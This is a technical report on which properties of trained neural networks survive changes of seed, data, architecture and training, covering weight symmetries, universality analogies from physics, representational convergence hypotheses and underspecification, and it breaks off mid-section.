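# Robustness of Trained Network Properties to Changes in Training Details

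## What it means for a trained network's property to survive a change in training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which training sets using examples. Training the same network twice on the same examples usually produces different weights, because training starts from random values and takes the examples in a random order. The two trained networks may still be closely alike in other ways, such as how often they make errors. This report is about which properties stay the same when the random numbers, the data, the network's design or the training method changes.

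Whether a property survives a change in training matters to anyone who tests trained networks. A finding that one model refuses dangerous requests is much more useful if the next model, trained a little differently, will refuse them too. The question also interests theorists, because physics has well-understood cases of universality, where large-scale behaviour hardly depends on small-scale detail, and some researchers suspect that neural networks show a version of it.

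### The parts of training, and what can differ between two runs

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide a deep learning system into architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is the form of the function: how many layers of units (neurons) it has, how wide they are and how each feeds the next. Most language models use the transformer, an architecture whose attention layers let each position in a text draw on other positions. The data are the examples, which for a language model means text in word-pieces called tokens. The task takes the form of an objective, or loss, a number that measures error. A language model's loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The learning rule fixes how the weights change at each step, and in its simplest version, gradient descent, it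 reads

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where θ is the full list of weights, ∇L is the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The software that applies the rule, usually in a more elaborate version, is the optimiser. Before the first step the weights need starting values, and the training program draws these at random.

A training run takes a network from its initial weights to its final ones. The run's seed is the number that fixes its controlled randomness, usually both the initial weights and the order of the data. To help researchers study the seed's effects, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) includes runs from ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with everything else the same. The software shuffled documents before packing them into sequences, so changing the seed changed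 the sequences themselves as well as their order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separated the two factors by comparing 160-million-weight runs that differed only in initial weights with runs that differed only in data order. It tracked which kinds of text had the most and least measured influence during training. The pattern barely changed with the initial weights and seemed somewhat more sensitive to data order.

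Developers train large language models in several stages. They first collect, filter and deduplicate text, and the sources, filters and mixing proportions make up the data recipe. Pretraining then starts from random weights and uses most of the data. Post-training turns the resulting base model into something people can use. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training of an already trained network, usually on far less data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document one such pipeline in full in *Olmo 3*. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, and then trained on long documents. From that base model they made one variant that writes out its reasoning and another that answers directly. They trained both on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement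 learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. They trained a third variant from the base model with reinforcement learning alone.

Two models can differ in seed, data recipe, architecture, size, objective, optimiser or post-training, so a claim that a property is robust means little unless it specifies the change. Shared training history also matters. The Olmo variants descend from one base model and may have inherited whatever they have in common. Agreement between two runs that each started from random weights is much stronger evidence.

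It is also much more expensive to get. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training their 32-billion-weight reasoning model at about $2.75 million, for about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Few groups will pay that twice to see the effect of changing the seed, so much of the evidence on seeds comes from small models.

### Levels of property

The properties one might compare range roughly from a network's outward behaviour to its internals, and safety-relevant behaviour is a separate case.

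| Level | What one compares between two networks |
|---|---|
| Loss | Average error on data held back from training |
| Answers on ordinary inputs | Individual outputs on inputs similar to the training data |
| Answers on unusual inputs | Individual outputs on inputs unlike the training data |
| Representations | The vector of internal activations that each network assigns to an input |
| Features and circuits | Directions or patterns in the activations that stand for something identifiable, and the connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation |
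| Weights | The trained values themselves |
| Safety-relevant behaviour | Refusals, deception, harmful advice and the like |

Persistence at one level of detail does not guarantee persistence at the next. Two networks that each get 80 of 100 questions right have the same accuracy, but they can share as few as 60 correct answers. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests was largely stable across seeds, with two outliers, both 410-million-weight runs whose loss had suddenly spiked. They also compared individual answers using Cohen's κ, which is 1 when two sets of answers match perfectly and 0 when they match no more often than chance. Agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, this means two networks choose the same answer on roughly 62 questions in 100.

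An intervention can likewise have some effects that hold across random seeds and others that don't. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes models of 3 billion weights that trained first on artificial strings from a formal language and then on ordinary text. Across three seeds, the extra stage raised the average score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but its effect on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A researcher with only one seed could have reported that the artificial strings hurt grammatical judgement or that they improved it.

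Two networks can also agree on ordinary inputs and disagree on unusual ones. The functions x and |x| are equal for every positive number and differ for every negative one, so testing on positive numbers cannot distinguish them. As Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a change of weights that preserves the output on every input must also preserve the loss, but some changes preserve the loss and alter the outputs. They also describe changes that preserve only the average loss over one distribution of data, with no guarantee for other data.

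Networks that give the same answers can still compute them differently. For example, one program can compute x² − y² by squaring both numbers and subtracting, and another by multiplying x − y by x + y, so their intermediate quantities differ. Networks can also contain the same information but give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read linguistic information such as parts of speech from the activations. The probes did about equally well from seed to seed, even though the same models' individual answers agreed only moderately. Equal probe scores show that the same information is present, but not that the networks store or use it in the same way. They therefore do not establish the universality hypothesis, the claim that networks trained separately on similar data learn similar features and circuits.

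Safety-relevant behaviour does not fit neatly into this ordering. A refusal is an answer, but the prompts that matter most for it are often unusual, because attackers write things that ordinary users would not. Two models could each refuse 98 of 100 harmful requests and fail on different ones. Whether the property has survived then depends on what someone wants to know, because the average refusal rate is the same but a particular attack may work on only one of the models.

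### Why weights do not compare directly

Weights look like the easiest thing to compare, since they are just lists of values. The trouble is that many different lists give the same function. Consider a network with one input x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by an incoming weight, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces the result by zero if it is negative (this last operation is called ReLU). The output adds up the two results, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. Let the first neuron have incoming weight 1, bias 0 and outgoing weight 3, and the second −2, 1 and 1:

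f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) + 1·ReLU(−2x + 1)

Swapping the two neurons changes the incoming weights from (1, −2) to (−2, 1), the biases from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the outgoing weights from (3, 1) to (1, 3). Every entry changes, but the function stays the same because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Both networks give 6 at x = 2 and 3 at x = −1. Comparing the two lists entry by entry can therefore be misleading, as averaging them shows. In the averaged network, both neurons have incoming weight −0.5, bias 0.5 and outgoing weight 2. This network gives 0 at x = 2 and 4 at x = −1, so it computes a different function from the one the two original networks share.

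For a whole layer, *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) writes the reordering as W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ, where W₁ and b₁ hold the incoming weights and biases, W₂ holds the outgoing weights, and P is a matrix that permutes the neurons. This leaves the network's output unchanged because ReLU and similar operations act on each neuron separately. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten neurons.

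Reordering is only one of these symmetries. In a ReLU network, one can double a neuron's incoming weight and bias and halve its outgoing weight without changing the output. Attention layers allow a wider range of changes. They compare positions in a text using two matrices, the query and key weights, which affect the output only through their product. As Zhao and colleagues describe, one can therefore apply any invertible matrix, such as a rotation, to the query side and undo it on the key side without changing the layer's output. A single coordinate of the query vector thus has no fixed meaning from one run to the next, and it makes more sense to compare the product. The hidden neurons of a ReLU layer do not allow a general rotation, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neurons' own axes from other directions.

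It is sometimes possible to remove the symmetries first and compare what remains. For networks that use the smooth function tanh in place of ReLU, mathematicians have proved that, under known conditions, two networks with the same function have the same weights up to reordering and sign flips. ReLU networks have further, hidden symmetries. For example, a neuron with incoming weight 0 outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search that found previously unknown symmetries, and also found symmetries in pretrained transformers. A difference in weights that remains after alignment may therefore be a real difference or another way of writing the same function.

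The problem is smaller when networks share part of their training. Ettinger and colleagues ran the second stage of training for their 32-billion-weight model twice in parallel and merged the results. Both runs started from the same pretrained weights, so their neurons presumably still lined up.

### Universality in physics

If some properties persist and others do not, one would like to know why. Simon and colleagues give behaviour common to many networks as one reason to expect a theory of deep learning, and they compare it with universality in physics, which physicists can already explain.

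A magnet's magnetisation weakens as the magnet is heated and vanishes at a critical temperature. Similarly, when a liquid and its vapour are heated in a sealed vessel, the difference between their densities shrinks and vanishes at the critical point, where the two become indistinguishable. Just below the critical temperature T_c, both quantities shrink as (T_c − T)^β, where β is called a critical exponent. The critical temperature varies between substances, from about 32 °C for ethane to 374 °C for water, but β is about 0.33 for ordinary fluids and for magnets whose atomic moments can point only up or down along one axis. It is slightly different, about 0.37, for magnets whose moments can point in any direction. Critical exponents seem to depend only on a few general features, such as the number of spatial dimensions, the range of the forces and the number of directions open to each moment.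 Experiments and calculations support this, though nobody has proved it in general.

Renormalisation explains why systems that differ in small-scale detail can share the same large-scale behaviour. Such systems form a universality class. Renormalisation repeats two steps. The first, coarse-graining, replaces a detailed description with one that keeps only larger-scale variables, such as the average moment of each block of atoms in a magnet. The second rescales the description so that blocks take the place of atoms. A description that these steps leave unchanged is a fixed point. Near a fixed point, a parameter is relevant if it grows under renormalisation and irrelevant if it fades. The details in which systems of the same universality class differ are irrelevant, so all of the systems approach the same fixed point. Temperature is relevant for a magnet, so an experimenter has to tune it to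 see critical behaviour. Whether training a network involves anything that can properly be called renormalisation is in dispute.

### An exact example: repeated summing

A calculation with random numbers illustrates the whole scheme. Jona-Lasinio's *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* uses it to derive the central limit theorem, the result that sums of many independent draws tend towards a Gaussian, or bell curve. The calculation groups independent draws from some distribution in pairs, replaces each pair with its sum divided by √2, and repeats these steps on the new numbers again and again. Summing is the coarse-graining and dividing is the rescaling.

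Cumulants make the effect easy to follow. They are a series of numbers that describe a distribution: the first is the mean, the second the variance, and the third and fourth give the skewness (lopsidedness) and the excess kurtosis (the weight of the tails compared with a Gaussian). When one adds independent draws, their cumulants add, so a pair has twice the m-th cumulant of a single draw. Dividing a random number by √2 divides its m-th cumulant by 2^(m/2). One step therefore multiplies the m-th cumulant by

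2 × 2^(−m/2) = 2^(1−m/2)

The factor is 1.41 for the mean, exactly 1 for the variance, 0.71 for the skewness and 0.5 for the excess kurtosis, and it keeps falling for higher cumulants. (Skewness and kurtosis are cumulants divided by powers of the variance, which does not change.) Start from the exponential distribution with mean 1, a lopsided curve that often describes waiting times:

| Steps | Draws combined | Mean | Variance | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
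|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.006 |

After ten steps the shape is almost exactly Gaussian, and any other starting distribution with finite variance would have approached the same shape. Skewness, kurtosis and all higher-order measures of shape are irrelevant, meaning that they fade with repeated steps. The mean is relevant, because it grows without limit unless it is exactly zero. Jona-Lasinio therefore works with distributions centred on zero, much as an experimenter sets the temperature to its critical value. The variance neither grows nor fades (physicists call such a parameter marginal), so there is a fixed point for each value of it. The variance is almost the only feature of the original distribution that affects the large-scale result.

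Independence matters as well. In a simplified magnet that Jona-Lasinio also treats, an interaction makes neighbouring blocks more likely to have the same sign. For one choice of its range and Gaussian moments of variance 1, the variance of a rescaled block converges to 1/(1 − 6b), where b is the inverse temperature. This limit is 2.5 at b = 0.1 and 25 at b = 0.16, and the variance diverges at the critical point, b = 1/6. There, dividing by √2 no longer gives a limit, but dividing by a larger number does. For shorter-range interactions, the new fixed point is not Gaussian.

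Sums of independent draws do not always approach a Gaussian. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped, but its tails fall off so slowly, as 1/x², that its variance is infinite. Amir (2019), in *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem*, shows that the sum of N Cauchy draws is also Cauchy, but N times as wide. Each step of the procedure above therefore multiplies the width by 2/√2, or about 1.41, without changing the shape. After ten steps, the distribution is 32 times as wide and no closer to a Gaussian. Dividing by 2 instead of √2 makes the Cauchy distribution a fixed point. Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group*, obtain a family of such fixed points by changing the divisor, and study which starting distributions converge to each one.

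Which of these outcomes occurs depends on the far tail, which can be very hard to see. Suppose that 999 draws in 1,000 come from a Gaussian of width 1 and the remaining one from a Cauchy of width 1. Under the original rule, the Gaussian part keeps its width, while the Cauchy part starts with an effective width of 0.001 and grows by a factor of 1.41 at each step. After ten steps the Cauchy part's width is only 0.03, and the sum looks Gaussian unless you examine its extremes. The two parts are equally wide after twenty steps, or about a million draws, and after thirty steps the Cauchy part is more than thirty times wider.

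## The view that similar data produce similar networks

Many researchers who think that trained networks resemble one another attribute the resemblance to the data rather than to renormalisation. The networks learn from similar data, and there may be few good ways to represent the structure in it. On this view, the random seed, the architecture and even the choice of dataset matter less as networks improve, because different datasets come from the same world.

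### From matching neurons to a shared model of reality

Early work on the question compared individual neurons. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained several networks and tried to match the neurons of one with those of another. They called learning convergent when the networks learned features that matched one to one, or groups of features that spanned similar low-dimensional spaces. Because the order of neurons is arbitrary, they tried matching them by one-to-one assignment, by predicting a neuron from a few neurons in the other network, and by clustering the neurons of both networks together. According to the summary in *Agent Embeddings* (2018), edge detectors in the early layers of image classifiers recurred reliably, while features closer to the meaning of an image sometimes differed. *Agent Embeddings* also applied the method to small networks that balance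 a pole on a cart. The networks that balanced it well chose different actions from one another, but their representations were more alike than those of the networks that balanced it badly.

Olah and colleagues stated this view as a general hypothesis in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay about studying image classifiers neuron by neuron. They argued that networks consist of features and circuits, and proposed the universality hypothesis, that analogous features and circuits appear in different models. They called it speculative and supported it with a few examples, such as curve detectors found in several well-known classifiers. Many later studies test it by matching features and circuits directly.

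Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and texts as the shadows and the world as the objects that cast them. Huh and colleagues count two networks as aligned if they place the same inputs close together, even if no individual neurons match. They predict that alignment will increase as networks become larger and more capable.

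### What Huh and colleagues measured

Their measure compares nearest neighbours. To compare a vision model with a language model, they took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images with the closest representations in the vision model, and for its caption, the ten other captions with the closest representations in the language model. The score is the average fraction of the ten neighbours that the two lists share. A score of 1 means the two lists match for every image. Random lists would share about 0.1 neighbours on average, for a score of about 0.01.

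A language model's alignment with the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well it predicted text. Alignment was higher for CLIP, a family of vision models trained with captions, but vision models trained without text showed the same trend. The best score was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, which is far above chance but far below full agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They took the highest score over all pairs of layers, which raises the result. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, dispute the measurement on technical grounds, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link with performance appears only under this nearest-neighbour measure.

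In a second experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with each other, grouping them by how many of 19 image-classification tasks they could solve. They found that the capable models had similar representations, while the weak ones varied. But 60 of the 78 were fairly small networks, many of them trained on synthetic images. The more capable models in this sample were probably also trained on more realistic images, so either capability or training data could explain the similarity.

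Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards convergence. The first is the number of tasks. Any representation that serves two tasks also serves each alone, so adding tasks can only shrink the set of adequate representations. The second is network size, because a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. These two pressures do not suffice, because recoding an adequate representation in a convoluted but reversible way does not make it inadequate. The third pressure is meant to exclude such recodings. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and Huh and colleagues conjecture that this tendency strengthens with size.

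"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also lists cases that its hypothesis does not cover. A sentence about freedom of speech has no obvious picture, so a vision model cannot learn everything that a language model can. Systems built for one narrow purpose may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. Some convergence may also come from researchers copying each other's designs, using the same hardware and often aiming for human-like performance.

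### The same noise, the same picture

By 2026 the case had broadened, with Simon and colleagues pointing to similarities in performance, data and representations. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, perform about as well as transformers when computing power, data and training recipe match. Datasets also share statistics. Images and sounds have similar power-law spectra, and word frequencies in many languages follow Zipf's law, another power law. As evidence of similar representations, Simon and colleagues cite Huh and colleagues, along with experiments that join part of one network to part of another. Huh and colleagues describe one such experiment, in which a network trained to recognise objects could be aligned with one trained to recognise places and still perform well, and the early layers were the most interchangeable.

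Their most striking example involves diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to real images and the network learns to estimate the clean ones. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. If the procedure adds no fresh randomness, a trained model always turns the same starting noise into the same image. Zhang and colleagues (2024), whom Simon and colleagues cite, found that models with different architectures, including a convolutional design and a transformer, produced nearly identical images from the same noise, even though nothing in the training data pairs a particular sample of noise with a particular image.

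A tiny example shows how this can happen. Let the training data be just two numbers, −1 and 1, and let the noise be Gaussian with width σ. The estimate of the clean number with the smallest average squared error, given a noisy value x, is

tanh(x/σ²)

which is the average of −1 and 1 weighted by how probable each is. At x = 0.5 and σ = 1 it is 0.46. Any network that is flexible enough and trains for long enough will approach this function, whatever its architecture. Removing the noise step by step then takes every positive starting value to 1 and every negative one to −1.

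A perfect denoiser for a finite training set would only return training examples. Real diffusion models produce new images, so they must miss this optimum, and to agree with each other they must miss it in much the same way. Simon and colleagues conclude that the architectures share inductive biases, meaning preferences among the many functions that fit the data. They cite work that accurately predicts the behaviour of diffusion models by assuming a preference for local computation, in which each part of the picture depends mostly on its surroundings. This evidence concerns changes of architecture and does not show that models trained on different images would agree.

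### A shared subspace of weights

Agreement between networks is least expected in their weights, but Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* to find it there across more than 1,200 models.

They compare models of one architecture at a time. For each layer, they stack the corresponding weights of all the models, subtract an average, and use a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the weights vary most. They keep enough of the leading directions to account for a chosen share of the variance. In its simplest form, this is principal component analysis. They then rebuild each model using only those directions and test whether it still works.

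For about 500 vision transformers, 16 directions per layer captured most of the variance. A few of these models, when rebuilt from those directions, scored 94.1% on average, compared with 94.4% for the originals. Models that were not used to find the directions scored 87.8% when rebuilt, compared with 91.3% for the originals. Sixteen or fewer directions also captured most of the variance in 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model and trained while the original weights stay fixed. Adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions performed much worse.

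How surprising this is depends on where the models started.

| Models | Number | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B adapters | 500 | One shared base model |
| Vision transformers | About 500 | Listed as fine-tuned |
| GPT-2 language models | 177 | Public models, many of them fine-tuned |
| LLaMA-3 8B language models | 50 | Fine-tuned |
| Flan-T5 language models | 8 | Fine-tuned |
| ResNet-50 image classifiers | 9 | Separate random weights |
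| Generators of 3D shapes | 20 | Separate random weights |
| StyleGAN2 image generators | 20 | Some separate, a few fine-tuned |

Excluding the mixed GPT-2 collection, at most 49 of these models began from their own random weights. For the others, the common base could itself produce a shared subspace. When fine-tuning changes a network only slightly, each step is approximately a combination of gradients computed at the base weights, so the base determines which directions are available and which are easy to move along. Kaushik and colleagues prove a result about this idealised case and offer it as motivation for their method, without claiming that it proves universality.

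The nine ResNet-50 classifiers are therefore the better test. They were trained on very different images, including faces, medical scans and house numbers. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt five of them, each time from directions found in the other eight models. With directions that captured 80% of the variance, the rebuilt models averaged 77.9% accuracy, against 81.0% for the originals. With 60%, they averaged 56.7%.

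These directions, however, describe individual filters, because the method treats each small filter in a convolutional layer as a separate vector. Most filters larger than 1×1 are 3×3 grids of nine weights. A standard ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million of these grids, and the 80% version stores about 2.1 million coefficients, so it describes a typical grid with one or two numbers instead of nine. Reordering the neurons only reorders the grids, so the comparison is fair. The classifiers share a small set of spatial patterns, much like the edge detectors that researchers had already seen recur. The result does not show whether they also share the pattern of connections between neurons, on which a network's computation depends heavily.

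### Explanations that need no renormalisation

The explanation closest to the Platonic hypothesis locates the cause in the data. Huh and colleagues work it out for an idealised world made up of discrete events, each of which one can observe as an image or as a text. They consider a contrastive learner, a network trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At its optimum, the inner product of two representations f(a) and f(b) is

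⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

where P(a,b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information. If two events each have probability 0.1 and occur together with probability 0.04, they coincide four times as often as chance would have it, and the logarithm is about 1.39. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text, these probabilities are the same for images as for texts. A vision model and a language model at their optima must then agree on all similarities, up to a constant.

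The derivation relies on strong assumptions. Real captions use "dog" for many different dogs, which breaks the one-to-one correspondence, and few language models train on a contrastive objective. The derivation also needs ample data and a sufficiently smooth distribution of events. Two findings suggest that it is still roughly right. Longer and more detailed captions, which come closer to a one-to-one correspondence, gave higher alignment. When Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near one another in photographs, the layout resembled both human colour perception and the layout obtained from language models.

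Philosophical objections concern what the networks are supposed to converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic account of it, partly because a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot settle what a representation is about. For example, if a pattern of activation occurs with both dogs and leads, its statistics alone do not determine whether it stands for dogs, for leads or for either. Both objections concern whether networks converge to a representation of reality, and neither gives a reason to doubt that two networks trained on similar data will be similar, which is all that robustness requires.

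Networks can also agree because their layers contain many neurons, with little influence from the data. Suppose that each neuron has random incoming weights and outputs 1 or −1 according to the sign of its weighted input. For two inputs at an angle θ, the expected product of a neuron's two outputs is 1 − 2θ/π, which is one third at 60°. The average over a layer of 100 such neurons typically differs from this value by about 0.09, and the average over 10,000 by about 0.009. Two wide layers therefore agree closely on how similar any two inputs are, even if no neuron in one matches any neuron in the other. This result assumes that the neurons are independent draws from the same distribution. Training generally makes them depend on one another, so the result may not hold for trained networks. Still, because untrained networks can agree in this way, agreement alone does not show that two networks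 learned the same thing.

In deep linear networks, which have several layers but no operation like ReLU between them, the training method can determine which of many equivalent sets of weights a network learns. Take one weight per layer and a target function of 6x. The weights 2 and 3 give this function, and so do 1 and 6, but the hidden activation is 2x in the first case and x in the second. With many neurons per layer, equivalent sets of weights can stretch some directions of the hidden layer and shrink others, so networks with identical outputs may differ in which inputs they represent as close together. A preference for small weights would rule out many of these alternatives. In the example, the sum of squared weights is 37 for 1 and 6, 13 for 2 and 3, and lowest, at 12, when both weights are √6. Implicit regularisation is a preference of this general kind that comes from the training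 procedure rather than from a term in the loss. Simon and colleagues cite a proof that implicit regularisation from stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch of examples, makes the representations of deep linear networks converge. The proof depends on linearity, so it does not cover practical networks, which are not linear.

Identifiability theorems assume that hidden variables generate the observations through some function. They show that a network at the global optimum of its objective must recover those variables up to a simple transformation, such as a rotation, so two networks that both reach the optimum differ only by such a transformation. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the Platonic hypothesis in these terms, with one hidden space generating every kind of data and learning inverting that process.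 According to Simon and colleagues, theorems of this type now cover supervised, self-supervised and unsupervised objectives. Each assumes a suitable generating process and describes the global optimum, which an actual training run may not reach.

### Natural abstractions

A related idea in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is the natural abstraction hypothesis. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, set it out in a series of posts that includes *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He proposes that the information about a system that matters far away from it usually fits into a short summary, that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones. The standard example is a gas. Someone across the room can predict nearly everything they care about from its temperature,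 pressure and volume, without tracking its enormous number of molecules. The hypothesis matters for alignment because if an AI system's internal concepts resemble human ones, it should be easier to find a concept such as honesty inside the system and to train the system towards it.

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Chan, Lang and Jenner found serious gaps in the programme's theory. Their main criticism was that Wentworth's theorems did not establish the hypothesis. The theorems describe which information survives at a distance, but they do not show that different learners will pick out that information and organise their thinking around it. A learner with little memory might drop some of it, and one with unusual goals might care more about details that do not survive.

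Wentworth and David Lorell have since proved results in *Natural Latents* (2025) that address part of this complaint. A coin of unknown bias illustrates the idea. Given the bias, the flips are independent of each other, and either half of a long series is enough to estimate the bias well. For example, 1,000 flips fix it to within about 1.6 percentage points. If two learners make the same predictions, and each uses a hidden variable with both of these properties, then each variable determines the other, so the learners can translate between them. The result holds approximately when the conditions do. This answers the complaint for concepts that behave like the coin's bias. Nobody has shown that honesty or human welfare is such a concept, or that a network with limited computing power would represent it in a form people could find.

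## The view that each training run produces its own result

Other researchers expect separately trained networks to differ in ways that matter. They think training data usually allow several solutions, and that accidents such as the initial weights determine which one a network reaches. They accept that average scores are similar from run to run, but doubt that we can predict much from equal scores about how two networks will behave on inputs unlike the test questions.

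### What the training data leave open

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

A model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose it must output 1 for one kind of object and −1 for another, using two cues, shape x₁ and colour x₂. In all the training and test data, both cues equal the right answer. The model computes

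f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and is therefore exactly right on all the data whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Because the cues always have the same value, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, and the difference w₁ − w₂ never moves from its initial value. A run that starts at (0.4, −0.2) ends at (0.8, 0.2) and relies mostly on shape. One that starts at (−0.3, 0.5) ends at (0.1, 0.9) and relies mostly on colour. No test from the same source can tell them apart. But given an object with the shape of the first kind and the colour of the second, the first model outputs 0.6 and the second −0.8, so they classify it differently.

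D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which a misleading cue improves accuracy on the training data. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Using the ink would improve the training accuracy of any network trained on those images, so one would expect every run to share the defect. If the problem is underspecification, identically trained networks should instead fail in different ways.

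D'Amour and colleagues' simplest case is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early infections then grow at the rate β − 1/D, and only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2, but the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 4.5%. When the researchers fitted the model to early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

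### Equal scores, different rules

The best-known early demonstration in language models came from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top. On ordinary held-out examples, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

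McCoy and colleagues then used a test that catches shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. This fails when subject and object swap places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." On these swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs. The runs were reasonably consistent in five of the test's six main categories, so the large variation was confined to one kind of sentence. It arose even though every run started from the same pretrained BERT.

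D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks from different seeds and fine-tuned a larger pretrained network, BiT, 30 times. They tested both sets on ordinary images, on corrupted versions of those images, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across runs | BiT: mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across runs |
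|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

The spread in accuracy between runs depends heavily on how the test images differ from ordinary ones. Pixelation increased the spread more than twentyfold for ResNet-50, while ObjectNet only about doubled it. A run's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, so a developer could not have used it to pick the more robust networks.

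The same group pretrained the language model BERT from five seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 models did about equally well at the task, but they differed in how closely their ratings associated women with the occupations in which more women work, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7.

Some of the spread between runs is luck, because a finite test set happens to favour some runs over others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimated how much of the spread would remain with an unlimited test set. Across 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller version of BERT on one task, the standard deviation of the error rate would fall from 0.80 percentage points to 0.21. For the larger version, it would fall from 2.24 to 2.08. Luck therefore accounts for most of the smaller model's spread but very little of the larger model's, and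 it cannot account for a range as wide as 0% to 66%.

### How a small difference grows

It may seem odd that the order of the examples, or a slightly different start, should have such effects. A loss with a single weight shows how it can:

L(w) = (w² − 1)²

The loss is lowest at w = 1 and w = −1. Gradient descent ends at 1 if it starts from 0.001 and at −1 if it starts from −0.001. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step near zero multiplies w by about 1.2, so a tiny difference grows. Near w = 1, each step multiplies a deviation by about 0.6, so a nudge of 0.001 soon disappears, though the same nudge at the start could have changed where training ended.

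Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, ran the equivalent experiment on real networks, mainly small image classifiers. They trained a network to a chosen point, made two copies, and slightly changed the weights of one, either by taking an extra training step on a random batch or by adding Gaussian noise. They then trained both copies to the end with the same data order and all other randomness fixed, so any final difference came from that change.

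They measured the difference in four ways. The simplest was the distance between the two lists of weights. The second was the loss barrier, which shows how far the loss rises on a straight line between the two networks:

max over α from 0 to 1 of [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ]

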